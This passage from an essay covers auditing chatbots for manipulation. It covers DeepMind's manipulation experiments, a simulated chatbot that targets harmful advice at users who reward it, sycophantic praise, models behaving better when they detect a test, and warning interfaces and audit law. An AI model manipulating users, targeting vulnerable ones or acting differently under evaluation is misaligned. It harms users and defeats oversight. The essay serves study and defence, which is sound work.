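A developer can then work on one mechanism at a time. For fearmongering, for example, it can ask testers to try to elicit it from the model, train a classifier to detect it, or penalise it in the reward. Google's Jigsaw unit has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and attempts to set groups against each other. Penalties based on human ratings are less reliable, because raters may miss manipulation or even like it.

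Personalisation probably deserves a higher rank when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. El-Sayed and colleagues rank it low because fitting a sound argument to the listener doesn't in itself undermine the listener's reasoning, though they note that it can lead to harmful results and make other tactics more effective. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot used personalisation to reserve its harmful advice for the users who would reward it.

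### A manipulation test with 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used part of this list to test the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, split an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

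- The first group read cards that favoured one side, without using AI.
- The second group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of promoting one side. Its instructions forbade deception and made-up information.
- The third group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or putting part of a bonus into their chosen investment. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were made up. The researchers explained this at the end and quizzed participants to check that they understood.

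Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and whether people changed. To measure attempts, they used another language model to check each reply about public policy for eight tactics, including false urgency, appeals to guilt and attempts to make users doubt their own perception. It detected at least one tactic in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a goal, and in 30.3% from the one instructed to manipulate.

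For the second measure, the researchers compared the chatbot groups with the people who read cards. The table shows what share of the participants who initially leaned away from the promoted side switched to it.

| | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the difference between 46% and 49% could easily be due to chance. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. Appeals to fear or guilt may have put people off, or the chatbot may have turned to guilt when people were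 already resisting.

Auditors therefore need to measure both manipulative tactics and changes of opinion. Counting tactics doesn't show how much a chatbot influences users, and a change of opinion doesn't prove manipulation, since good arguments also change minds. If a chatbot tries to make Nora feel guilty and fails, it has still treated her badly. If it changes her mind without using any of the eight tactics, someone should check whether its arguments were sound.

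The results also varied by subject and country. The chatbots were most effective in finance, where 62% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot put some of their bonus into their investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and participants found it repetitive. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A good result for British users discussing politics is therefore weak evidence about Indian users choosing supplements.

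The exact rates of manipulation are uncertain. The model that judged the replies was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a harder set. People also struggle with such cases, and experts and laypeople often disagreed with each other.

The main experiment measured instructed influence, because both chatbots had instructions to promote one side. The researchers came closer to measuring trained influence in simulated conversations, where they told the model only to help a simulated participant reach a decision. The model used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when told to manipulate. Researchers could test for trained influence in real people by giving those neutral instructions to models trained on different objectives and comparing the results.

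Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would with customers. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to counter this. Auditors could also check whether the test results match the model's behaviour in real conversations.

### Why average scores miss small groups

Suppose a chatbot manipulates only 2% of its users, as in one version of Williams and colleagues' simulation. An auditor scores how well it treats each user, from 0 to 100. Even if the chatbot scores zero with those 2% and 100 with everyone else, its average is still 98. The auditor could easily mistake that 2-point drop for ordinary variation between tests.

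A small test may not include any of these users. If the auditor picks test users at random, each has a 98% chance of being outside the group, so the chance that all n of them are outside it is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs this figure to be no higher than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The auditor therefore needs 149 people. If the chatbot manipulates only one user in a thousand, the number rises to 2,995.

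One affected user is rarely enough, though. A sample of 149 would include about three on average, and a bad reply to one of them could look like an accident. To estimate how often the chatbot manipulates people in the group, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, the auditor would need about 100 of them and would have to pick about 5,000 people at random to find that many. Even in the Google DeepMind study, if 2% of participants had belonged to such a group, each of the three conditions in each of the nine studies would have included only seven or eight of them, too few for such an estimate.

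Auditors should test people who may be especially vulnerable, such as those who are lonely, in debt or heavily dependent on a chatbot, and report the results for each group separately. Recruiting 100 people directly from one of these groups is much cheaper than finding them through a general sample. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups to future work, along with companionship and mental health. These tests require caution, partly because researchers can't ethically give a depressed person a chatbot they expect to be harmful, but researchers can start with simulated users or past conversations.

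Auditors may also not know which group to test, especially if the chatbot picks out users by something as arbitrary as a favourite colour. They could start with the conversations that received the highest ratings or rewards. Training makes the behaviour in those conversations more common, so harmful replies among them are a warning sign even if auditors don't yet know what the affected users have in common.

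### Access to real conversations

AI companies hold their users' conversations with chatbots and decide who may study them. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that the law should guarantee outsiders access. Belli co-founded what became Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, when social media companies were starting to share internal data with researchers. This sharing was voluntary, so the companies could stop it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political ads in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

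Chatbots are harder to study than social media because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Researchers can ask people to donate their chats, but this is slow, and volunteers may not include the people most affected. Belli adds that the main laws on AI testing rely mostly on companies to assess themselves, and let each company choose its methods and decide what counts as harmful.

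Belli prefers the approach of EU food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities take samples. The comparison works less well for manipulation, because experts disagree about whether a reply is manipulative, whereas inspectors can agree on whether a sausage contains salmonella. A chatbot may also respond differently to an inspector than to a lonely user. A law on manipulation would therefore have to name specific conduct and require tests with the users most at risk. Belli's argument about access doesn't depend on the comparison, because auditors have little power over a company that can dismiss them at will.

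The EU will soon give researchers some access to data about ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess risks such as harm to minors and mental well-being, commission independent audits, and give approved researchers data to study these risks. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is not clear whether the rules cover ordinary chats. They think the chat function could be covered as a "related system". If it isn't, researchers may be able to study how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not how it talks to lonely users.

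Illinois has gone further on audits, but for other dangers. A law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law does not cover flattery or emotional pleas. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that the auditors check whether companies follow their own standards.

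Companies can object that reward signals and weights are trade secrets, and that publishing them would help competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that some details should stay confidential and proposes giving auditors secure access to them instead. The Illinois law takes this approach. Auditors get all the materials they need but must follow the developer's confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The public sees only a redacted report, and no state body has an explicit right to the full one.

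A company's wish to keep its training methods secret doesn't justify hiding their effects on users. An auditor can report how often a chatbot praises weak business plans, and to whom, without revealing how heavily the company weighted any reward signal. Users' privacy is a stronger reason to limit access, since people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by running automated checks on the company's own computers and taking away only totals, though they would still need permission to read some conversations to see whether the checks work.

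### Warnings during a conversation

A warning on the screen could help users during a conversation, whereas an audit report may come out months later. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that flags manipulation as it happens. In the study, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky decisions.

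About half the participants used the new interface. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. When participants clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. Participants could also open a summary at any time, which counted the tactics so far.

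People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and considered its advice more biased. But most didn't confront it. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

The tags were accurate because the researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When two human readers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them. A chatbot that has learned from users' ratings to flatter them may have no such plan to display. The experiment shows that accurate warnings can help, but not that anyone can yet produce them for influence that comes from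 training.

The study also doesn't show what happens when a warning is wrong, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot and distrust was always justified. A faulty detector might lead people to reject good advice from an honest chatbot, such as a suggestion to see a doctor.

People also tire of warnings. In early interviews, participants found a detailed panel beside the chat overwhelming and mostly ignored it, so the final version interrupted users only once and left the rest optional. Each participant had only one conversation of seven to ten messages, too short to show whether daily users would keep reading the tags. Smith and colleagues also raise the danger of a "protective honeypot", where the warnings reassure users that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave. Participants couldn't leave before their seventh message,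 so the experiment doesn't show whether the interface would have prompted them to.

### Oversight and individual consent

Oversight can protect people in ways that consent can't. A user can't inspect reward signals or compare her conversations with those of thousands of other users. If a chatbot encourages 2% of its users to harm themselves, a regulator should stop it rather than ask the company to write a clearer notice.

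Many influences are less harmful, and people reasonably disagree about them. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot often praises weak business plans but that few users lose money as a result, and the regulator allows it because the harm is small. The regulator's approval doesn't mean that Nora has consented to the flattery, and she may still want a frank opinion. Similarly, in placebo research with authorised deception, an ethics committee checks the risks, but each participant still decides whether to take part.

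Oversight can make consent to these influences better informed. Nora can't check a company's claim that its chatbot is honest, but an auditor can, and can publish the results in terms she understands. The auditor can also check whether refusing the influence works, by giving the chatbot the same weak plans in its plain and encouraging settings. If it praises nearly all of them in both, Nora's choice of setting makes no real difference. An outside auditor could also check the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after April 2025. Auditors would have to repeat the tests after major updates, because Nora's agreement to one version doesn't cover what the next one has learned.
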